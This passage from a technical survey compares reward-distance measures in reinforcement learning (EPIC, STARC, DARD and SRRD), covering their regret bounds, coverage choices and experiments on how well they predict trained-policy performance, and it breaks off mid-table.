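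The choice between EPIC and STARC then depends on facts about deployment that a designer can often find out. If the policy will run in the training environment, or in one with a good simulator, STARC computed for that environment is the better measure. New starting states alone are no reason to switch to EPIC, because the standard STARC distance doesn't use the start distribution. Rewards that order policies identically under one start distribution also do so under all others, provided every state was reachable under the original one. If the designer can list the plausible environments, it seems sensible to compute STARC in each and take the largest value. This would detect the conflict between the coin rewards as long as the list includes an environment with a fair coin.

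If other people will train new policies on the reward in places nobody can describe, only a bound like EPIC's is available. The most useful evidence is then how much the choice of policy will matter there. Suppose the best and worst true returns in deployment differ by at least s times ‖R‖₂/(1 − γ). Dividing EPIC's bound by that range limits normalized regret to

16 · K · D / s.

For the fair coin, s is 0.02 and the limit is 16, which is useless. For the coin that always lands heads, s is about 2 and K rises to 8, so the limit is 0.63, which is still loose but rules out a total loss.

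### Are all pairs of policies too many?

STARC's bound covers losses between policies that training may never produce. One argument for including them comes from the earlier example, in which a learned reward ranks three states A, C, B instead of A, B, C and the rollout method misses the error. A comparison over all pairs of policies includes a pair in which one policy goes to B and the other to C, so it detects the error before A becomes unreachable. If the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the learned reward swaps the last two, the standard STARC distance is 0.5. The strict criterion therefore gives some protection against a changed environment, even though STARC is computed for a fixed one.

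The obvious relaxation, counting only optimal policies, also fails mathematically. In the three-option example, the true reward for a, b and c could be (1, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0.5, 0.999), with the proxy (1, 0.5, 1.001). Both true rewards make a the optimal choice, so a distance that gives a lower bound on optimal-policy regret must be zero between them. By the triangle inequality, both are then equally far from the proxy. But the normalized regret from optimizing the proxy is 1 under the first and 0.002 under the second. Moving 0.999 and 1.001 closer to 1 makes the ratio between these regrets arbitrarily large, so no pseudometric can bound this kind of regret from both sides up to constants.

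A weaker relaxation is to count policies whose proxy return is nearly the best. The next table uses the original true reward (1, 0.5, 0) and varies the proxy reward for c. The middle column assumes that training ends with a proxy return that falls short of the best by at most 0.1% of the range of proxy returns.

| Proxy reward for c | Largest loss at the exact optimum | Largest loss within 0.1% of it | Largest loss over all pairs |
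|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All-pairs regret is far too strict in the first row for anyone who can train that well, but not in the second, because a tiny shortfall in proxy return there already permits a loss of half the range. A designer who knows how close training gets to the optimum could use this to set the criterion, but designers rarely know this for large neural networks.

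Chatbot developers usually stop long before the optimum, so they need to compare the starting policy with the final one. All-pairs regret also includes many comparisons that start from policies they don't have. Fixing the starting policy gives a tighter bound. If the system in the first row starts with the proportions in the data, it can lose at most 0.245, about half the all-pairs figure, as long as its proxy return doesn't fall.

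## Which transitions the rewards should be compared on

A distance also depends on the transitions used to compare the two rewards. EPIC uses transitions both in the averages that remove shaping and in the correlation between the canonical rewards. With too few transitions, the comparison can miss the error that an optimized policy later exploits, as happened with Mirage, the reward with a false goal. But if a designer includes every conceivable transition, much of the comparison may rest on meaningless values of the learned reward.

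### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room (an example from Wulfe and colleagues). These can far outnumber the possible moves. On a line of 100 positions where each move goes one step left or right, only 198 of the 10,000 pairs of positions are possible moves. A reward model that is perfect on those 198 can still have a large EPIC distance because of its errors on the other 9,802.

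EPIC also compares rewards on moves that are impossible in the current environment, in case the environment changes. Wulfe and colleagues accept that, without knowledge of the environment, it is reasonable to treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on impossible moves. But real changes are usually limited. For example, moving a wall in a maze allows some new steps between neighboring cells, but it doesn't allow jumps from one end of the maze to the other.

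Impossible transitions also loosen EPIC's regret bound, which is why Gleave and colleagues advise against giving them much weight. In a grid with 100 cells and 4 actions, uniform coverage of all transitions allows the coverage ratio K to reach 40,000. If every action has a single outcome, uniform coverage of only the possible transitions lowers that limit to 400. But the proof requires independent draws, which produce impossible transitions.

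Leaving out the last step of the proof, which converts the bound to units of ‖R‖₂, resolves this conflict. The bound is then

regret ≤ 4 · K · σ · D / (1 − γ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward over the coverage distribution. This version holds for any coverage distribution, including one with only possible transitions. The averages inside the canonical form still include impossible moves, however.

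### How DARD removes shaping

Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to change those averages. It needs a transition model, which can be a simulator or a neural network that predicts the next state. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

DARD transforms each reward with a formula like EPIC's, but takes the next states from a transition model. S′ is the model's predicted state after a random action in s, and S″ is its predicted state after a random action in s′. The actions densely cover the whole range because a policy may try any of them during training. DARD is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution.

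Shaping cancels as before:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S″) | γ² · (average Φ of S″) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γ · (average Φ of S′) |
| −γR(S′, A, S″) | γ · (average Φ of S′) − γ² · (average Φ of S″) |

The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ and not S′. Suppose a system on the line moves from position 1 to position 2. Then S′ is 0 or 2 and S″ is 1 or 3, so the term includes a jump from 0 to 3. This is much closer to a possible move than most of the jumps in EPIC's averages, but the learned reward may never have been trained on one like it.

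The cancellation works with any transition model, even a wrong one, so errors in the model can't create a distance between two rewards that differ only by shaping, but they can affect other comparisons. In an example from the paper, a model learned from driving data never predicts a collision because collisions are rare. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions may then get a distance of zero. If the coverage data contain a collision, the first term of the formula still reveals the disagreement.

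### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, a system steers toward a random goal while avoiding other moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They trained policies on each reward and scored them with the true reward, so the experiments directly measure the loss from using a proxy.

One reward in the test, "Feasibility", equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on all others. Two more were fitted to the shaped reward's values by regression, one on real transitions and the other on random pairs of states like those in EPIC's averages. The last was learned from preferences between short pieces of behavior. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under random coverage, averaged over five runs.

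| Reward | Bouncing Balls: EPIC | DARD | Return | Reacher: EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, random pairs | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

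The two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls trained equally good policies, but their EPIC distances were 0.014 and 0.690. The main difference between them was whether their training data included impossible moves, so the comparison isolates the cause of this gap well. People can't sensibly judge impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting, so training every reward on random pairs isn't practical.

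In Reacher, EPIC places the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much as those trained on the regression reward. The difference of 0.017 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so EPIC may not distinguish the two rewards. DARD orders them correctly, and its difference of 0.014 is almost five standard errors. When the transitions come from an expert policy, DARD gives distances of 0.184 for the regression reward and 0.251 for the preference reward, while EPIC gives 0.175 and 0.170.

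The tests favored DARD somewhat. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers chose input features, such as the squared distance a ball travels in one step, that would make the learned rewards unreliable on impossible moves. In Reacher, they added a reward for reaching the target and lengthened the time steps, because DARD needs neighboring transitions to have clearly different rewards.

DARD distances also aren't comparable across tasks. In Reacher, a distance of 0.064 accompanies a loss of about 50 points. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on a learned reward at a distance of 0.110 did better than those trained on the true reward, probably because shaping made the learned reward easier to train on.

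Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model barely changed most distances. The main exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The expert keeps the arm near the target, where tiny movements determine whether the arm earns the reward for reaching it. The learned model predicted movements that were too large and took the arm clearly out of range. This made the rewards easier to predict, so the regression reward looked better than it was.

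Another experiment used 128 random combinations of Reacher's three reward components and shows how coverage can exaggerate a harmless difference between rewards. Some rewards had almost no penalty for large actions but a large bonus for reaching the target. Policies trained on them moved quickly to the target, incurred a large penalty for a few steps, and then stayed nearly still, so their true return was high. The DARD distances of these rewards were large under random coverage because random actions are often large, so the difference in the penalty matters on every step. This pattern disappeared under expert coverage, where most actions are small.

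### DARD's weaknesses

DARD subtracts the rewards of nearby transitions, so if those rewards are almost equal, what remains may be mostly noise. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across a maze but only 0.01 among neighboring transitions, and a learned reward adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across the whole maze, the true and learned rewards have a correlation of 0.99995 and a Pearson distance of 0.005. Subtracting the reward level that neighboring transitions share leaves signal and noise equally large, so the correlation drops to about 0.71 and the distance rises to about 0.38.

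Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, a task from the original EPIC experiments. Under random coverage, a regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times longer, so that neighboring rewards differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006. Many robots act in short time steps and receive smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal, so this problem could affect many real uses.

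The paper that introduced DARD proves that it is a pseudometric but gives no bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's transformed reward may order policies differently from the original reward, which is an obstacle to proving such a bound. This can happen because DARD's last term depends on s and s′ together in a way that shaping can't. EPIC avoids this problem because its canonical reward is a shaped version of the original, so a bound on regret under one carries over to the other. Applying DARD's transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

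The fair-coin example rules out a bound on *normalized* regret for DARD as well as EPIC. With both actions equally likely, all of DARD's averages are zero for the two coin rewards, so DARD leaves them unchanged and gives the same tiny distance as EPIC. DARD uses the transition model to select which rewards to use, but unlike STARC it doesn't average an action's reward over its possible outcomes.

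Skalse and colleagues also prove that DARD isn't complete, so the distance can be positive even when there is no regret. Their example has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the action. Both rewards are 0 on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one reward gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards, yet their DARD distance is 0.998 when states and actions are independent and equally likely.

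That example depends on coverage that includes impossible transitions. If the coverage includes only possible transitions, as in the experiments by Wulfe and colleagues, both transformed rewards are zero everywhere and their correlation is undefined. The objection still holds, because on the line of positions, two rewards that agree on every possible step but differ on jumps of three can have a positive distance, since the last term includes those jumps.

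### When the data contain few transitions

EPIC and DARD both assume that the reward is available for any transition their formulas use. Sometimes a designer has only a log of transitions and their rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* introduces the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for this case. In the paper's example, a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but fewer than 400 can appear in a log if the system can only step to a neighboring cell.

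Missing transitions leave some of the shaping in place. EPIC cancels the potential of state s by subtracting the average reward over all transitions out of s, since each of those rewards includes −Φ(s). Suppose Φ(s) is 10 and the log contains only a quarter of those transitions. If we sum the logged rewards but divide by the full number of transitions, we cancel only 2.5 of the 10, so 7.5 remains.

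EPIC's canonical value for a transition should not depend on the choice of potential. In the paper's simulation with eight states, the standard deviation of a single transition's value over 1,000 random potentials was 0 when the sample included every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

Dividing by the number of moves actually found cancels Φ(s) completely, but it brings in the average potential of the states that follow s in the log. If those states differ from one s to another, their potentials don't cancel in the correlation. SRRD adds four terms to deal with them:

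C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)
+ γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ contains those that follow s, except for states where the task ends. S₃ contains every state where a logged transition starts, and S₄ every state where one ends. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ the states that follow those in S₂. Rewards for moves from S₁ to S₅ cancel the potentials of S₁ but introduce those of S₅, which the last term cancels. The other added terms cancel the potentials of S₂ and S₆ in the same way.

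The first six terms use moves that the environment allows, so the log is likely to contain many of them. The last two terms use moves between states that may be far apart. Some of these moves are always in the log, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄, but most may be missing.

The next table shows how much shaping each method leaves in the worst case, when all the moves that don't follow the environment's transitions are missing. It leaves out constants, which don't affect the correlation. The percentages assume that potentials change little over a step or two.

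| Distance | Remaining shaping | Share left, γ = 0.7 | Share left, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 100% | 100% |
| DARD | γ² · (Φ one step after s′) − γ · (Φ one step after s) | 70% | 99% |
| SRRD | γ³ · (Φ two steps after s′) − γ² · (Φ two steps after s) | 49% | 98% |

SRRD moves the leftover shaping further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. This helps at γ = 0.7, the value in the paper's main tests on missing transitions, but hardly at all at γ = 0.99. If potentials vary at random from state to state, averaging over many later states also shrinks the leftover shaping.

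### SRRD's guarantees

The paper compares EPIC, DARD and SRRD by the largest possible ratio of leftover shaping to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, this ratio is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. These bounds assume that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that both samples contain the same transitions, and that few of the moves that follow the environment's transitions are missing.

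This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. The proof limits the leftover shaping to 2M in all three worst cases, then divides by an upper limit on the canonical reward. That upper limit is Z times the number of remaining terms, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. SRRD gets the best bound because its formula has more terms, not because the proof shows that less shaping remains. The paper acknowledges that the actual errors may not follow this order.

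SRRD also has a regret bound of 32 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ), twice EPIC's. One step of the proof assumes that all the sets of later states are the same, as they are with full coverage. But with full coverage SRRD is identical to EPIC, so the proof doesn't establish the bound for the sparse data that SRRD is meant to handle.

### Recognizing equivalent rewards and agents

The first SRRD experiments used a 20×20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. The researchers took a reward and a shaped copy of it, sampled transitions from each with a random policy, and computed the distance, which should be zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the system could move only to neighboring cells, EPIC did little better than a correlation with no correction for shaping.

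These tests check only for false alarms, so a useless measure that gave every pair of rewards a distance of zero would pass perfectly. Adding random noise of up to five times the largest reward made all the methods do about as badly as the plain correlation.

A smaller experiment shows that SRRD can also fail at its main task. It compared two shaped versions of one reward on a 15×15 grid, using only moves that the grid allows. The distance should again be zero, but SRRD gave about 0.58 on all of these moves and 0.56 to 0.64 on moves sampled from different policies. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to 0.70.

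In experiments, filling in missing rewards with a regression model helped when the rewards were simple functions of position, but made the results worse for random or wave-shaped rewards. It also brings back the original objection to EPIC, because it relies on predicted rewards for transitions that nobody has observed.

A second set of experiments tested whether distances could be used to identify the agent behind a reward. The researchers used rewards inferred from agents' behavior or defined by hand, and gave each new reward the most common label among its nearest neighbors. Across seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Most gaps were only a few percentage points, but in a drone combat game, accuracy on one kind of inferred reward was 78.3% for SRRD, 65.1%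 for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC.

Identifying agents is useful for studying behavior, but it doesn't measure regret. A classifier can identify agents from any consistent difference between their rewards, even one that has no effect on the best policy. Neither set of experiments involved training a policy on one reward and scoring it with another, so there is no direct evidence that SRRD predicts regret better than EPIC or DARD.

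### What a choice of coverage assumes

Knowing which transitions are possible settles only part of the dispute, because the distance also depends on how much weight each transition gets. In the three-option example, every option is possible and shaping can only add a constant, so EPIC, DARD and SRRD give the same distance. That distance is 0.37 when c makes up 1% of the coverage. Best-of-16 sampling selects c about 15% of the time. If c makes up that share of the coverage and a and b split the rest equally, the distance is 0.83. The right weight for c depends on how strongly a designer plans to optimize the proxy.

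| Coverage | Assumption about deployment | Assumption about optimization |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of states | Any move may become possible | The policy may go anywhere |
| Possible transitions, with broad weights | The allowed moves stay the same | The policy may go anywhere it can reach |
| Transitions from existing behavior | The environment stays the same | The policy stays close to that behavior |
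| Transitions from an expert | The environment stays the same | Training on the proxy leads to similar behavior |

The last assumption is the riskiest, because the designer is trying to find out whether the proxy leads to expert behavior. DARD's two kinds of sampling can also rest on different assumptions. DARD may try every action from each state in the data, but if the data come from an expert, it still examines only what happens one or two steps from the expert's path.

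*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by how closely its ranking of whole trajectories matches the true reward's. It argues that this is a strong test if the trajectories are numerous and cover a wide range of behavior. Real trajectories contain no impossible moves, so using them avoids the problem that DARD addresses. But they reveal an error like Mirage's only if some of them reach the false goal.

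*PoEM* (2026) predicts the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward by combining existing policies. The paper recommends calibrating the method on the kind of samples where the designer wants to evaluate the new policy. A score on held-out samples then measures how much of the new reward's variation the existing policies can explain. If the score is low, the designer should train another policy or make no prediction. Because the score is an average, it can be high even when there is a rare but large error.

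For a fixed environment, it seems best to remove shaping using transitions that are possible in that environment, then compute the correlation on a mixture of transitions from existing behavior, random exploration and a policy partly trained on the proxy. Training that policy uses some of the computation that distances are supposed to save, but it is the only one of the three sources whose training favors transitions the proxy overvalues.

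## How closely distances have tracked regret in experiments

Two studies tested whether reward distances predict regret, using far more rewards than the handful in PointMaze, and got conflicting results. In small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that regret rose fairly reliably with EPIC distance, and more reliably with STARC distances. On simulated robot tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relation between EPIC distance and the performance of trained policies.

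### Random environments

Skalse and colleagues generated 192 environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Each action could lead to about five of the 32 states. For each reward, they drew a normally distributed random number for each of the 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state. They then made some rewards sparse (with probability 20%), rescaled some (70%), added a constant to some (30%) and shaped some with a random potential (50%).

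Two rewards made this way are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the distances between them would hardly vary. To widen the range, the researchers blended the first reward into the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with each blend. If the two rewards are perpendicular and equally large, the EPIC distances run from 0.03 to 0.71. The researchers did this for 16 pairs of rewards per environment, which gave 49,152 comparisons.

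They found the best and worst policies for each reward with value iteration, an algorithm that computes optimal policies from known transition probabilities. They estimated each policy's return from 32 episodes, one from each starting state. Their measure averages the normalized regret from optimizing the blend instead of the first reward with the normalized regret from optimizing the first reward instead of the blend. This is less strict than the worst-case regret in the STARC theorems because it involves only optimal policies.

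The study covered 222 distances (the published count of 223 includes regret itself). They combine six ways of canonicalizing a reward with various norms for scaling the result and measuring the difference between two rewards. The table gives correlations with regret for four of the six canonicalization methods. The weighted norms weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count.

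| Canonicalization | L2 norms | L1 norms | Weighted L2 norms | Range over all norms, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | −0.05 to 0.63 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.05 to 0.83 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalization with 40 of the 42 choices of norms. Without the scaling step, every distance had a correlation with regret below 0.34.

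Much of EPIC's disadvantage comes from impossible transitions, which make up about 84% of all transitions here. Giving them no weight raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, more than half way to VAL's 0.856. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that doesn't average over next states and therefore isn't a STARC metric. It measures the difference with a weighted norm, which probably has much of the same effect as averaging.

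EPIC's lowest correlation, 0.052, came from scaling with a norm that ignores impossible transitions and then measuring the difference with one that includes them. A likely cause is the sparse rewards, which have five or six nonzero entries on average, usually with at most one on a possible transition. The scaling step can therefore divide by a tiny number and magnify entries that have no effect on any policy. VAL avoids this because it gives all next states of an action the same value, whether or not they are possible.

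These environments suit STARC well. The rewards for different outcomes of an action are independent, so averaging over outcomes matters a lot. STARC's advantage over a weighted version of EPIC may be smaller where each action has a single outcome, as in many robot simulators.

### Rewards written by language models

In iterative reward design, a language model writes reward functions as code, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains policies on them, and the language model revises a reward using feedback on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each iteration's best reward and the *reference reward*, the hand-written reward that comes with each task and is hidden from the language model.

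The experiments ran four methods (Eureka, RDA, CARD and Gran Turismo) with ten seeds and five iterations each. The tasks were ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer, and four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (half-cheetah, hopper, reacher and swimmer). Each distance used 1,024 transitions from a competent policy and 128 samples to remove the shaping. The competent policy was scripted for Meta-World and trained on the reference reward for MuJoCo.

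| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the best rewards | About 0.2 (Gran Turismo: 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change over five iterations | Up to +0.06 | −0.10 (CARD) to +0.08 (RDA) |
| Rank correlation with benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The language model's rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. But a useful distance should correlate strongly and negatively with the score, and these correlations are close to zero, though they reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

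The distances also tended to grow during the search. The distance rose significantly in 10 of the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and fell significantly in 1. The researchers conclude that the search improves the policy without recovering the reference reward. This fits poorly with the survey by Yu and colleagues, who treat a lower EPIC distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model.

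### Other studies with trained policies

A few recent studies report reward distances alongside policy results, though none was designed to test the relation between them. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for robot arms by minimizing its EPIC distance from a signal that rises with each completed subtask. On four Meta-World tasks, the model's distance from the hand-written reward was 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other learned rewards. Policies trained on it also learned faster than those trained on the others.

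On one of these tasks, Push, those policies did better than policies trained on the hand-written reward, though the learned reward had a distance of 0.54, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.42. As with the preference reward in PointMaze, no distance could have predicted this.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) learned rewards from experts with different goals. On four of five MuJoCo tasks, the better version of the paper's method had a lower average EPIC distance than an older method, and its policies generally performed better.

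But the EPIC distance missed large performance differences between versions of the older method, which requires the user to specify how many kinds of behavior the data contain. On the hopper task, the method did well with the correct number, 3, and clearly worse with 6 or 12, yet the EPIC distances were nearly the same, at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.70 respectively.

On the fifth task, Reacher, a robot arm can reach a target with its elbow up or down, and the true reward is the same either way. The new method learned a separate reward for each elbow position, and each reward penalized the other position. These rewards were 0.71 from the true reward on average, farther than some of the older method's rewards, although the new method's policies did better. Taking the higher of the two rewards at each step reduced the distance to 0.54. A reward that penalizes one of two equally good solutions can therefore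 be far from the true reward and cause little regret.

One of the four methods in BIRD comes from *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model wrote rewards for a racing game. The researchers measured how similar each reward was to the expert-designed reward behind GT Sophy, a superhuman racing program, by correlating the two. More similar rewards tended to produce slightly better finishing places, with a correlation of −0.177 between similarity and place (first place counts as 0). They trained these policies for a fifth of the usual time. After full training, 3 of the 10 final rewards produced better average places than the expert's reward.

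Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether seeing a ranking measure helps people design rewards. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's preferences. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see how their reward scored each trajectory, but only six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

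This suggests that a ranking measure can help people design rewards, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons before it was clearly better than chance at predicting which trained policy a judge would prefer.

### Why the two main studies disagree

A narrow range of distances explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In the random environments, the distances have a standard deviation of about 0.22 for perpendicular rewards of equal size. If distance and performance had the same linear relation on the robot tasks, with the same scatter around the line, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.015 for the correlation to shrink from 0.78 to 0.08. On Meta-World, the gap between Gran Turismo and the other three methods is enough to produce a standard deviation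 of about 0.04, which would give a correlation above 0.2 in magnitude.

Scores also vary little on six of the ten Meta-World tasks because published methods almost always solve them, so the remaining differences are mostly noise. If the correlation is zero on those six tasks, a pooled correlation of −0.08 would mean an average of about −0.2 on the other four.

The analysis also leaves out the rewards that failed. In one Eureka run on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. An analysis like BIRD's would include only the best of these. A distance could identify every useless reward and still show no correlation among the selected ones. This omission seems the most likely single reason for the weak result, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports no distances for rejected candidates,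 so this is a conjecture.

The pooling may weaken the correlation further. The researchers ranked the scores within each task but apparently not the distances, so if typical distances differ from task to task, that adds noise.

BIRD's correlations don't measure how well EPIC predicts regret, because they use benchmark scores, whereas EPIC's theorem limits the loss of return under the reference reward. On Meta-World, the score is the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task at least once, while the reference reward gives up to 10 points on every step for reaching, grasping and placing. A policy that places an object and then knocks it away gets a full score but loses reference return. On the hopper task, the score is the distance traveled, but the reference reward also includes a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for large actions.

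**Imperfect training** is another difference between the studies. Value iteration finds the optimal policy no matter how hard a reward would be to learn from. BIRD trained each policy for a million steps with PPO at its default settings. The researchers chose this modest setup because a stronger learner solves several Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward. The score therefore depends partly on how easy a reward is to learn from, which EPIC ignores by design. RDA also starts each policy from the best earlier one, so its scores partly reflect earlier rewards.

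The results on the Push task support this explanation, and so does Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. But nobody has measured how much of BIRD's weak correlation comes from training. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* treats matching the true reward and being able to train policies as separate goals, and aims for the first.

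Early stopping may have hidden some failures. The runs in the distance analysis stopped training based on the benchmark score, and stopping at a good score can prevent the later decline that a large distance predicts. The researchers note that early stopping affects which rewards survive, but they don't estimate the size of this effect.

Coverage could also affect how well a distance tracks regret. A competent policy rarely makes a beginner's mistakes, but a reward has to guide a policy that is still learning. A competent policy also rarely visits states where a proxy gives too much reward, which is how Mirage went undetected in PointMaze. The BIRD researchers used only coverage from a competent policy, so the effect of coverage on their result is unknown.

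Finally, **the reference reward may be a bad target**, so a reward closer to it isn't necessarily better. On two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that earned about as much by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place. However, HumanoidBench wasn't part of the distance analysis. On Meta-World, human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score, so the score probably reflects the intended task better there, though this doesn't test the reference rewards themselves.

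### An experiment to separate the explanations

One set of training runs could test nearly all of these explanations. It would use the four MuJoCo tasks, plus the four Meta-World tasks that current methods don't reliably solve, with about 40 rewards per task at EPIC distances spread from 0 to 0.7. These would include the reference reward, accepted and rejected candidates from a language model, and blends of the reference with random rewards. Five policies per reward would train from scratch for 10 million steps each, with regular checkpoints and no early stopping. The total would be about 16 billion steps, compared with about 43 billion in BIRD's main Meta-World and MuJoCo runs.

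The researchers would then compute the correlation between distance and performance in several ways, changing one choice at a time.

| Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| All rewards, or only the best of each group of candidates | The correlation is strong for all rewards and weak for the best ones: selection and narrow range |
| Return under the reference reward, or benchmark score | It is stronger for the return: the score measures something else |
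| Policies after 10 million steps, or after 1 million | It is stronger after 10 million: imperfect training |
| The final policy, or the checkpoint with the best score | It is stronger for the final policy: early stopping |
| Transitions from a competent policy, a random one, or one partly trained on the proxy | It is stronger for the last two: coverage |
| Return under the reference reward, or blind human ratings | It is strong for the return and weak for the ratings: a bad reference reward |

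An easier first step would be to rerun the comparison in random environments. Keeping only pairs with EPIC distances between 0.15 and 0.45 would show how much a narrow range lowers the correlation of 0.778. Replacing value iteration with short PPO runs on the same rewards, while keeping the distances and the definition of regret the same, would show how much imperfect training lowers it.

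## Estimating a reward distance in practice

The exact formulas for EPIC and STARC average over every state and action. Researchers can compute these averages in a random environment with 32 states, but they have to estimate them from samples for a robot arm with continuous positions and speeds. EPIC and STARC estimates differ in how much computation they require and in their sampling error.

### Sampling EPIC

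Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC, a distance meant to hold in any environment, in four steps:

1. Draw n transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of m pairs (x, u), where x is a state and u is an action.
3. Compute the canonical value of each transition in the first batch under both rewards, using the second batch for the averages.
4. Compute the correlation ρ between the two lists of canonical values. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

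The third step uses the average reward for leaving a state s,

h(s) = (1/m) · Σ R(s, u, x),

where the sum runs over the second batch and x serves as the next state. The canonical value is then

R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The exact formula has one more term, but it is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation.

Shaping cancels in this estimate no matter how small the second batch is. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes h(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential of the states in that batch. The canonical value therefore changes by γ²Φ̄ − γΦ̄, the same amount for every transition. This assumes every reward in the formula is available, but many are missing from a log of past transitions.

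Computing h for one state takes m evaluations of the reward. Along a rollout, each next state is also the start of the next transition, so the total is about n × m evaluations. Doubling both batches quadruples that number. Batches of 4,096 need about 17 million evaluations of each reward, and batches of 32,768 need about 1.07 billion. A large reward model that takes 10 milliseconds per evaluation would need about two days for the smaller batches without parallel processing. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, the computation for DARD and SRRD can grow as n × m², because some of their averages pair up states within the second batch.

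Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards in PointMass, a task in which a point accelerates along a line. NPEC searches for the closest equivalent reward, and ERC correlates the returns of whole episodes.

| Method | Seeds | Time | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
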